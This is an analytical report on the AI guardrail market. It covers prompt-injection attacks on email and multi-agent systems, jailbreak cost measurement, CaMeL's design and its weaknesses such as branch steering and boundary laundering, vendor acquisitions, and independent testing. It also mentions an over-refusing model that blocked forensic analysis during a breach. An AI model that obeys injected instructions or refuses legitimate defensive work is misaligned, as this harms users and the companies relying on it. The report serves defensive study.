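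Talos concludes that guardrails "accomplished little" when they did engage, which is slightly stronger than its cases support. Novices repeatedly received requests for proof of authorisation, and one model refused to run an exploit against a live website without it. Another repeatedly resisted the operator of a network of hijacked televisions, but only after it had built the basic attack software. Refusals delayed some of these people a lot. After repeated refusals, one of them switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

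These logs show that real attackers can succeed without the elaborate searches that researchers use, so a product's performance on plain requests matters. They don't show how often attackers succeed, because Talos gives no success rates. People who leave their files exposed may be less careful than most criminals, and anyone a model stopped at the first request may also have left little to find.

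The logs provide even less evidence about the products in this market. Talos uses "guardrails" for whatever makes a model refuse, including its training, and doesn't test any guardrail sold separately. Its cases involve users who misused a model, so they provide no evidence about prompt injections hidden in emails.

A detector that sees only text can't distinguish an authorised security tester from an attacker when both type the same request, whatever threshold it uses. Cisco Talos itself couldn't always tell which it was looking at. Blocking the request also stops legitimate defensive work, a problem that Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls the "safety penalty". In July 2026, for example, the main cloud model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data during a breach.

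### Measuring the price of an attack

A guardrail that an expert can beat may still be worth buying, for the same reason that people lock their doors. Every security control fails against someone, but a lock that takes ten minutes to pick sends many burglars elsewhere and gives the neighbours time to notice.

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. Herley supports part of this, noting that attackers seldom adapt for free and that it is reasonable to assume limits on their knowledge and money. Rando and colleagues accept that layers of imperfect defences have clearly protected users, but worry that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test. They also think the field may have improved average-case security while barely improving the worst case, which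 becomes more serious as models become more capable.

If the aim is to make attacks take more effort, it makes sense to measure that effort. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a "work factor", the effort needed to break a system, from older security research. They imagine one model that writes a defamatory article on the first request and another that writes it only on the tenth. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

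A *Conference Report* from 1996 describes an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, in which students tried to break into a computer system. The times between breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach is about 22% in each hour, however long the students have already spent trying. The calculation with 100 independent tries uses the same assumption, but for each try instead of each hour.

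*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for the expected cost of a successful jailbreak:

cost per success = average budget spent per goal ÷ attack success rate

Dividing the cost of a successful attack with the defence by the cost without it shows how many times more expensive the defence makes an attack. If an attack always works on an unprotected model, a detector that stops 98% of independent tries multiplies the average cost of a success by 50. But if each try costs one cent, that raises the attacker's average cost to only 50 cents.

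A guardrail may also add less work for an attacker who adapts. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro test, PIGuard stopped every standard injection, which would make the number of attempts per success infinite. But in the scenarios where the adaptive search succeeded, its median number of attempts was only about three and a half times as high with PIGuard as without it.

An estimate of how much computation an attacker needs also depends on which attack the testers tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation that three kinds of attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The table gives their results for two sizes of the same model, in trillions of arithmetic operations.

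| Attack | Model with 0.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising text with the model's internal numbers | 20.0 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Stock templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

A tester who used only the first attack would report that the larger model took 20 times as much computation to break. An attacker would use the templates and need less than three times as much. Even that amount is tiny, since a data-centre graphics chip can in principle perform 23 trillion operations in a fraction of a second. These are small models, but a buyer of any product should also ask about the cheapest attack that worked and whether its cost would deter anyone.

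*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The researchers built jailbreaks by combining 67 mostly public techniques and tested them on models with their developers' own safeguards. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the researchers could give only a minimum cost for those two.

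That minimum applies to someone who searches in the same way. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 became universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 63 of 1,000 in the random search. If each test cost the same, expertise would lower the price from $58 to roughly $5, not counting the expert's time. Like the random search, the experts found no universal jailbreaks for the Claude and GPT models. But the tests left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and Timm and colleagues say that passing doesn't guarantee security.

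Combining attack success and attacker effort in one score can hide both. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes counting a successful jailbreak for less if it took more steps. With the paper's settings, however, a success that uses the entire step budget still scores at least 0.8 out of 1, so the scores for a system jailbroken immediately and one jailbroken at the last step would differ by at most 0.2. A curve of success rate against budget is more useful, because buyers can look up the rate for the budget of the attacker they worry about.

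Such a curve is better evidence of security than a single success rate, but it can change overnight. Each successful attack sets an upper limit on the true cost of breaking the defense, and a cheaper attack, or a published tool that automates an expensive one, lowers that limit even if the product hasn't changed. Reusing an attack also lowers the cost per target. An injection that costs $5,000 to develop costs $5 per target if it works on a thousand companies with the same guardrail.

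Security also depends on what else an attacker can do. Someone who wants a model's help in finding weaknesses in other people's apps can switch to an uncensored model, as one of the people in the Talos logs did, so making one model harder to jailbreak may only lead attackers to use another. But an attacker who wants a particular company's contracts has to get past that company's defences or find a way in that doesn't involve its language model.

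## What still protects a system when detection fails?

An attacker who gets an email past a detector still has to make the agent do something harmful. If the agent can read mail but not send it, the attacker can't make it forward a contract by email. A company that limits its agents this way depends less on its detector.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a nonprofit whose lists of software risks many auditors and buyers use as a baseline. In August, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which advises developers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output can go, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as writing, "Stop trying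 to build a model that cannot be fooled". OWASP advises developers to instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

OWASP bases three quarters of its ranking of language model risks on practitioners' votes and the rest on 6,639 classified incidents. Prompt injection came first, although it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so few clean exploits reach public databases. But the incident count would also be low if attackers rarely tried prompt injection or victims rarely noticed it. The votes and the incidents agreed much better on "excessive agency", which rose from sixth place to third.

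### Taking permissions away

Excessive agency is a weakness that lets a model's bad output cause damage, whatever made the output bad. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the previous edition, traces it to functions the job doesn't need, permissions that are too broad, and freedom to take serious actions without approval. In its example, a developer builds an assistant to summarise mail, but its plug-in can also send mail. An attacker's email gets the assistant to search the inbox and forward what it finds.

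The developer could use a plug-in that only reads mail, give the plug-in read-only access to the mail service, or require the user to press "send". Read-only access is an example of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. It works even if the plug-in has a flaw, because the mail service itself blocks sending. OWASP recommends that the systems that carry out an action, not a language model, decide whether it is allowed. The 2026 edition also calls for fixed rules that recheck each privileged call and its details just before it runs, according to Respan (2026), which sells red-teaming software.

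To steal data through indirect injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send something out. The Agents Rule of Two, which Willison (2025) discusses in the series *Prompt injection*, is based on not giving one agent all three. Copilot had all three in EchoLeak. Ways of sending data out are easy to overlook. An agent without an email tool may still be able to leak data by inviting an outsider to a meeting or displaying an image from an attacker's website.

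Coding agents need to run commands, so developers often put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. A sandbox can keep an agent away from the company's other systems, but it doesn't block permitted actions that the user didn't want. If the sandbox contains a password and allows connections to a site where anyone can post, a hijacked agent can publish the password there.

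A company can also require a person to approve serious actions. A high approval rate doesn't show that people approve carelessly. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, a perfectly careful user who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9%. Maccherone, in *The Cure for Excessive Agency Is More Agency*, nevertheless considers human approval already refuted, citing Anthropic data in which users approved 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. When an agent asks to send a file, the request should show the actual recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary of them.

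### An email assistant with and without a detector

Suppose the agent that enters suppliers' delivery dates in the team calendar can initially access all of the employee's mail, files and calendars. The company then limits it to reading one folder of supplier mail and adding entries to the team calendar. It can no longer send or delete mail, open other files, invite guests or display outside links and images. The table shows which harms an attacker's email could still cause.

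| Harm | Detector alone | Limited permissions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a contract to the attacker | Remains if the detector misses the email | Prevented | Prevented |
| The agent deletes mail or sends it in the employee's name | Remains if the detector misses the email | Prevented | Prevented |
| The agent enters a false delivery date | Remains if the detector misses the email | Remains | Remains if the detector misses the email |
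| The agent copies a supplier's confidential prices into the team calendar | Remains if the detector misses the email | Remains | Remains if the detector misses the email |
| A false alarm keeps a real delivery date out of the calendar | Remains | Does not arise | Remains |

If a detector is the only protection, an attacker who gets one email past it can use everything the employee can. Restricting permissions limits the worst harm to a bad calendar entry. Adding a detector would reduce that risk but cause false alarms, so some companies could reasonably decide not to buy one.

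But the limited agent is less useful. To answer suppliers' questions using their contracts, an agent needs access to private data and untrusted email, and a way to send messages. The company can't remove any of these without giving up the task.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed CaMeL for tasks like this (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It builds on a design with two language models that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). One model plans the work without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools.

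Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the delivery date in a supplier's latest email and send it to Dana in the warehouse. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the date and sends it to Dana.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it as a variable, so the planning model never sees the text.
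3. The program passes the email to the second model, called the quarantined model, and asks for the date. Instructions in the email may fool this model, but it can only return a value to the program.
4. The interpreter labels the value with its origin and any limits on who may read it. These labels, called capabilities, also pass to anything the program computes from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policy. For example, the policy can forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The interpreter can then block the call or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

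If an email contains an injected instruction to forward a contract, the instruction fails because the program has no step that forwards contracts and nothing in the email can add one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

This protection should hold for any wording, including attacks that people haven't invented yet, as long as the interpreter works correctly. A detector's score, by contrast, depends on which attacks the tester tried.

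### Results on AgentDojo, and what they cost

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti also helped build, is the main test bed for these defences. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office workspace, bank, Slack workspace and travel service. Testers plant injections in the results of the agent's tools, each aimed at one of 35 attacker goals. The test records whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

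*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59. So did Progent, which controls an agent's privileges with programmable rules, but at least 20 attacks succeeded against it. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL and Progent to their test, which may have affected the scores.

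CaMeL's completion rate depends partly on whether the tool descriptions specify the format of each tool's results. The planning model has to write code to process those results before it receives any, and AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't specify the format. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to every description, as CaMeL's developers had done. A buyer who sees a low completion rate should check whether the tester did the same.

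Some losses remain even with good descriptions. If a date turns out to be in an email's attachment, an ordinary agent can decide to open the attachment, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model anticipated it. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planning models may make CaMeL more practical. One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design CaMeL.

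Many secure designs deliberately give up some flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 researchers that Willison (2025) discusses under the same title, describes patterns that prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. The researchers consider the extra security worth that loss.

CaMeL also costs more to run. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as it did without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which proposes a cheaper alternative.

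In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues extended the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Running 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each, cost $5.40. Adding a consistency check on the structure of web pages raised the cost to $11.57. The planning model produced about three times as many output tokens as the quarantined models combined, because its plans had to cover the many things that might appear on the screen.

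### Attacks that stay inside the plan

Even with CaMeL, a supplier's email can lead the quarantined model to return false information, such as a false delivery date, which the program will then send to Dana as planned. An injection may also be able to change the account number on a payment without adding a step. A policy could require the number to come from the company's own records, but someone has to write that policy.

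An attacker can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the program cancels an order when the email reports a delay and confirms it otherwise, an attacker can get the order cancelled by falsely reporting a delay. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a failure of control-flow integrity because the plan already allowed both actions, but a company can still lose an important order this way.

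CaMeL also treats everything in the user's request as trusted. If an employee pastes text from an attacker's website into that request, the planning model will process it as part of the instructions.

Even the rules on data can fail if the interpreter has a flaw. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, describes a mathematical language for proving how information can flow through agents. The researchers found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some indirect influences. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a delay. If the email doesn't mention one, the interpreter may label "no" as trusted, even though the value depended on the email. They also found that CaMeL could leak information when retrying a plan that a policy had blocked.

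*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds checks before a plan runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. These checks could catch a plan that breaks a rule, but they can't determine whether a supplier's delivery date is true.

### Several agents working together

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a second agent for information on job applicants from a database, then asked a third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. When the researchers planted an injection in the database, the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

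The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user. The third agent's planning model therefore read the injection as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which the receiving agent's planning model can read, and another for data, which it can't. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel.

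The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among several agents. They paired every task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacks per model.

| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL on each agent | ASR with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
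| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on it. Multi-CaMeL's result is easier to trust because its design blocks the route that the successful attacks used. But it still has the original interpreter's trouble with indirect influences, and it covers only systems in which each agent takes instructions from a single agent above it. It doesn't yet protect agents that share a memory or message each other freely.

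### When the text itself does the harm

These controls do little against a jailbreak when the answer itself is harmful. Someone who gets a chat assistant to explain how to make a weapon doesn't need it to open a file or send an email. CaMeL wouldn't help either, because it treats the user's instructions as trusted, and here the user is making the harmful request. The operator has to rely on the model's training, detectors that check prompts and answers, and banning users.

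Some operators can limit the model's answers instead. A shop could have the model choose from replies its staff have written, so a customer who jailbreaks it gets, at worst, the wrong reply. Other customers could then no longer get answers to questions the staff hadn't anticipated.

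## Who sells these products, and how independent are the sellers?

A company can restrict an agent's permissions itself, but it usually gets its detectors and attack tools from someone else. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell guardrails alongside the models they host in their clouds. Security companies such as Check Point, F5 and CrowdStrike add them to products that already protect customers' networks and computers. Some start-ups specialise in AI security, consultancies charge to test systems by attacking them, and model developers supply their own safeguards, such as Anthropic's injection probes.

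### What customers pay for

Cloud providers usually charge for the amount of text they scan. In December 2024, Amazon cut the price of the content filters in Bedrock Guardrails, which include its check for prompt attacks, to 15 cents per 1,000 text units. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, so scanning a million prompts of 2,000 characters each would cost $300. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of them and someone spent a minute on each alert, reviewing the false alarms would take about 83 hours, so the scanning fee may be the smallest part of a guardrail's cost.

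Security companies mostly sell subscriptions to a platform, at prices they negotiate with each customer. Red-teaming software also tends to come as a subscription, which lets a team repeat its tests after every change. Consultancies and expert teams sell fixed engagements, in which they attack an agreed set of systems for a set period and then deliver a report that describes the systems as they were during that period.

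Open tools such as garak (NVIDIA), PyRIT (Microsoft) and Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) are free to download, though users still pay for computing and staff. All three companies have AI businesses, so their tools aren't necessarily neutral.

### Who bought whom

Larger companies have bought, or agreed to buy, many of the specialists, including Aim Security (which found EchoLeak), Dreadnode (whose platform attacked Llama Scout) and Zenity (where Fomin works). The research company Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* counts eight such deals in 18 months, together worth more than $2 billion, and more followed in 2026. In the table, "stated" prices came from one of the companies or its investors, and "reported" prices came from the press or analysts. A dash means the table gives no figure.

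| Agreed or announced | Buyer | Target | Price | Stated or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million | Reported (estimate) |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Reported |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | About $180 million | Stated |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | Reported |
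| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Stated |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | About $190 million in net cash | Stated |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | About $260 million | Reported |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Not disclosed | – |
| August 2026 | Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | – | – |
| August 2026 | Fortinet | Virtue AI | – | – |
| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | $400 million | Reported |
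| November 2026 | CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | $95 million | Reported |
| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million | Stated |

Reported prices can be much too high. SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne acquires AI security startup Prompt Security* (2025) repeated a press report that valued Prompt Security at $250 million to $300 million. A month later, SentinelOne's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US financial regulator, put the price at about $180 million in cash and shares. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* also gave an estimate well above the roughly $190 million Check Point later recorded. Check Point's figure is for net cash, so it may leave out other payments, and the true gap could be smaller. CrowdStrike didn't disclose what it was paying for Fiddler and Dreadnode, so the Wall Street Journal's figures for those deals may also be too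 high.

F5 stated a price of $700 million for Zenity and expects the start-up to add $20 million to its revenue this financial year, according to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026). The deal should close by April and F5's financial year ends in September, so the $20 million covers roughly half a year of sales. That would put the price at about 17 times Zenity's annual revenue, which makes sense only if F5 expects to sell far more of the product later.

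A high acquisition price may reflect a good product, since a buyer can inspect the vendor's training data and test its detector in private. It may also reflect other motives that Forrester lists for these deals, including hiring experts, getting to market sooner and not being the only large security company without an AI product. Those motives don't depend on how well the detector resists an attacker who adapts.

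Some specialists have stayed independent. HiddenLayer, based in Austin, raised $100 million in September 2026 and plans to spend it on protecting AI coding agents while they run (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). HiddenLayer doesn't have to fit its product into a larger company's platform, but it still profits when customers believe they need protection. Its investors will also want a return, and a sale is a common way to get one. CalypsoAI raised a little over $40 million before F5 agreed to buy it for $180 million, according to its investor Paladin Capital Group. A start-up may therefore change owners during a customer's three-year contract.

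Developers of AI models are buying security companies too. In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to acquire Opaque Systems, which uses hardware to protect sensitive data while AI programs process it, and Cohere announced a deal to buy AISLE, which finds and repairs software flaws (Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). Those businesses are only related to guardrails and red-teaming, but OpenAI acquired a red-teaming tool when it bought Promptfoo.

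### Selling both the test and the remedy

When Check Point acquired Lakera, it got both a guardrail, Guard, and an automated tester, Red (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *CrowdStrike and Check Point extend their AI security capabilities with new acquisitions*). CalypsoAI also offered both. CrowdStrike is assembling the same combination from several companies. It already has Pangea's guardrail, and Dreadnode will add a platform that runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian will then use the weaknesses Dreadnode finds to recommend improvements (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*).

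A company that sells both the test and the guardrail benefits if the test finds many weaknesses before the guardrail is sold and very few afterward. Each weakness found before the sale is a reason to buy the guardrail.

A seller could make a guardrail look effective without inventing any figures. Suppose every attack on a system has a 1% chance of success, and the guardrail makes no difference. If the seller first tests the system without the guardrail and allows 100 independent attempts per goal, it will measure an attack success rate of about 63%. If it then tests with the guardrail and allows only one attempt, it will measure 1%. Both figures are correct, but a sales presentation comparing them would seem to show a huge improvement. Changing the judge between the two tests could have a similar effect.

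The seller might also train its guardrail on the attacks its own testing tool found, and then use the same tool for the second test. The score would improve even if the guardrail had learned to block only the techniques that tool uses most. This could happen without intent to mislead, because training on known weaknesses is a sensible way to fix them.

A before-and-after comparison from a single seller is therefore weak evidence unless outsiders can inspect the rules and the attacks, though none of this shows that any of these companies has skewed a test.

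### The sellers' case for combining them

Sellers have a reasonable argument for testing their own guardrails. An in-house tester can see the detector's scores and training data, and that knowledge makes attacks stronger, as it did against MELON. An in-house team should therefore find weaknesses that an outsider with the same budget would miss, and its colleagues can start fixing them the same day. A separate testing company would have to send a report, and the customer would then have to persuade the guardrail's vendor to act on it.

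F5 makes a related argument for joining two kinds of protection. Its software sits between agents and the applications they call, so it can block a request, but it has no information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity keeps a record of each agent's purpose and what it can reach, but it can intervene only as far as each agent platform allows. F5's chief product officer, Kunal Anand, said that "a perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action" (quoted in Otto, 2026, *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million*).

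In Anand's example, a calendar invitation contains a hidden instruction. F5 says the combined product would block the instruction but let the agent read the invitation and keep working. The companies also plan to train Zenity's models on data from F5's traffic, and to use Zenity's information about normal behaviour in F5's controls.

This is plausible, because a guardrail that compares actions with goals needs information about those goals. Such a guardrail would still perform poorly when the attacker's action resembles the user's. The companies announced the deal on 3 December 2026, so the argument so far rests on a design rather than results.

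Customers may also prefer to buy from one supplier. Check Point presented the Lakera deal as completing an "end-to-end AI security stack", and Palo Alto Networks (2025) promised protection for the "entire AI lifecycle" when it closed its purchase of Protect AI. Forrester agrees that customers will no longer have to connect separate products themselves, but warns that the integration will take time.

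In-house testing is useful for improving a guardrail, but it gives customers only weak evidence that the guardrail works, because the seller decides which results to release.

### When a model developer owns the test

Businesses use Promptfoo to find security problems in AI systems they are developing, including systems built on models that compete with OpenAI's. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for managing agents, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026).

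OpenAI could favor its own models through small decisions, such as which new attacks to add first, which model acts as the default judge and which platforms get the best support. For example, it would be easy to add an attack that OpenAI has already trained its models to resist, and the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. These decisions would be harder to notice than changes to the tests that flatter OpenAI's models. Such changes would be risky because the tool is open source, so anyone can read the code and compare versions.

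If customers run their tests on a testing service's servers, the service's owner could also see which attacks work on competitors' models, unless the contract prevents this.

Other companies are in a similar position to OpenAI. Microsoft, for example, makes PyRIT and also sells models, guardrails and a red-teaming agent. A buyer comparing two developers' models can reduce the problem by running tools from more than one company and choosing the judge and the number of attempts before testing.

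### Guardrails that come in a bundle

Forrester advises customers to ask whether their suppliers will bundle AI security or sell it separately. Bundling protects companies that would never have shopped for a guardrail. Microsoft's check for injections in email, for example, is on by default for customers who already have the right licence.

Bundling also makes products harder to compare. Suppose a bundled guardrail catches 60% of the attacks in a company's own test, and a specialist's product that costs $50,000 a year catches 80% with no more false alarms. If the bundled guardrail is free, the company can decide whether the extra 20 percentage points are worth $50,000 a year. But if the supplier has raised the price of the whole platform to pay for the guardrail, the company is already paying for the weaker product and can't tell how much. The company may also never run the test, because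 nobody has to decide separately whether to buy the guardrail.

Sellers of large platforms can win customers for reasons unrelated to how well their products detect attacks. In November 2026, CrowdStrike agreed to buy the network-security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion in shares. CrowdStrike said the deal would give it a way to sell its platform to about 8,000 customers, according to Jones (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9 billion amid turbulent threat environment*. Prompt injection is very unlikely to have been the main reason for a deal of that size, but the deal would also help CrowdStrike sell its guardrails to those customers, even if a specialist's guardrails were better.

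Acquisitions can also make old evidence hard to use. Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails, and a score from 2024 may be a poor guide to the renamed product. Protect AI maintained the open scanner LLM Guard, which its developers archived in July 2026, about a year after Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI. The purchase may not have been the cause, but a company that had built on LLM Guard had to replace it or maintain the code itself.

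### Buyers who can't see quality

When CrowdStrike bought Pangea, it said the technology would let customers block up to 99% of malicious prompts in under 30 milliseconds, SiliconANGLE reported. Kumar measured the same detection rate but also found many false alarms, which CrowdStrike's figure doesn't cover.

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of used cars to explain what can happen when buyers can't judge quality. To apply the argument to guardrails, suppose a good one is worth $100,000 a year to a customer and costs $70,000 to provide, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the products are good but customers can't tell which, a guardrail is worth $60,000 to them on average, so they won't pay more than that. Sellers of good guardrails can't cover their costs and leave the market. Customers then realise that only bad guardrails remain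 and offer at most $20,000. Good guardrails go unsold, even though both sellers and customers would have gained from trading them.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied this argument to security software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They argued that customers have no good reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay extra for security, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

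Akerlof's used-car market only partly resembles this one. His sellers know which cars are bad, but Anderson and Moore noted that a software vendor often doesn't know how secure its own product is. This is especially true of guardrails. DataSentinel's developers, for example, couldn't foresee the attacks that would beat it. Even an honest seller in that position can't warn buyers. A guardrail's quality can also change after the sale, when someone finds a new attack, whereas most of a used car's faults are there when the customer buys it.

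Customers will notice delays and false alarms within weeks, but they may never notice a missed attack. This gives sellers a reason to reduce delays and false alarms even if the product then misses more attacks. If customers complain about false alarms, for example, a vendor can raise the detector's threshold. The complaints will stop and customers will probably think the product has improved, although more attacks will get through.

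This market also has not shrunk, unlike the one in Akerlof's example. SentinelOne's recurring revenue from AI security has tripled, with Prompt Security among the fastest-growing parts, according to CTech's *SentinelOne's $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. But sales can grow even if customers can't judge what they are buying. Some may want a guardrail mainly to tell an auditor or their board that they have one.

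Akerlof suggested that guarantees and brand names can make up for what buyers can't see. A well-known security company risks its reputation only if customers can trace a breach to its guardrail, and a successful injection may leave no evidence. A guarantee would be more informative. For example, a vendor could promise a refund if an agreed red team achieved more than a stated number of goals within a stated number of attempts. A vendor that expected to fail would find this promise expensive, so customers could infer more about a vendor's confidence in its product from the promise than from a claimed 98% detection rate.

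## What do independent laboratories, standards and laws require?

A vendor's refund guarantee is worth more if someone outside the company runs the test. In 2026, SecureIQLab and NSS Labs, two laboratories in Austin, Texas, set out to test guardrails from many vendors using a common method. Standards and laws call for companies to test their AI systems, but they generally don't set a result the systems must reach.

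### SecureIQLab's 32 scenarios

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a plan for comparing guardrails, also called AI firewalls. The lab places each product between an application and its model, where it can check text going in both directions. The plan has 32 scenarios, of which 24 test protection against attacks and other harms. The other eight are legitimate uses that a product might wrongly block.

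| Group | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Direct, indirect and disguised prompt injection; card numbers in prompts; floods of requests |
| Output | 13 | Extraction of confidential data or the operator's instructions; dangerous code; invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | Hidden instructions or false information in documents the model looks up |
| False positives | 8 | Security training material; quoted attacks; ticket numbers that resemble passwords; long documents |

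Many of the 24 scenarios have little to do with prompt injection or jailbreaks. A product can earn points by limiting how many requests a user sends, or by detecting that a model has made up an academic reference. A buyer who mainly worries about injected emails should therefore look at the results for individual scenarios rather than the total score.

The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents, and only one scenario directly tests whether a product stops a manipulated model from using its tools unsafely. The results should give the company with the supplier-email agent some idea of how well a product finds instructions hidden in documents, but much less idea of whether it would stop the agent from forwarding a contract.

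The false positive scenarios include several kinds of input that researchers have found detectors handle badly, such as harmless text that mentions attacks and documents too long for a small classifier. Like the prompts in NotInject, these scenarios are deliberately difficult, so they can't measure how often a product would interrupt ordinary work.

### How the scoring works

A product scores 100% for an attack it blocks and logs, 75% for one it blocks without a useful log, 25% for one it only logs, and 0% for one it neither blocks nor logs. Logs deserve some credit because investigators need them after a breach, but a score that combines logging with blocking can hide a large difference in protection.

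With equal weights, a product that blocks every attack but logs none scores 75%, and so does a product that logs every attack but lets a third through. SecureIQLab also weights results by risk and relevance to businesses, but its scoring rules don't give the weights. Buyers should ask for the share of attacks blocked in each scenario.

The lab tests each product with its vendor's recommended default settings. This is fair to customers who will never change those settings, but products may have very different false positive rates at their defaults, as those on GuardionAI's leaderboard did.

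SecureIQLab considered 18 products, including Check Point's Lakera, SentinelOne's Prompt Security, Google Model Armor and guardrails from F5, Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare. Its list does not include Amazon's or Microsoft's guardrails, and it does not show which products the lab tested.

### What vendors can do about a bad result

Before testing begins, vendors can comment on how the lab has configured their products. They later receive preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. If the lab confirms a configuration error, it can run a limited retest. It promises to apply any scoring change to every vendor.

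A vendor can also ask to withdraw at any time before the dispute period ends, even after seeing its scores. SecureIQLab accepts only three reasons: the product is outside the test's scope, it isn't generally available, or publishing the results wouldn't serve the public interest. The report lists a product withdrawn after testing as "Tested, not published", which doesn't show whether the product did badly.

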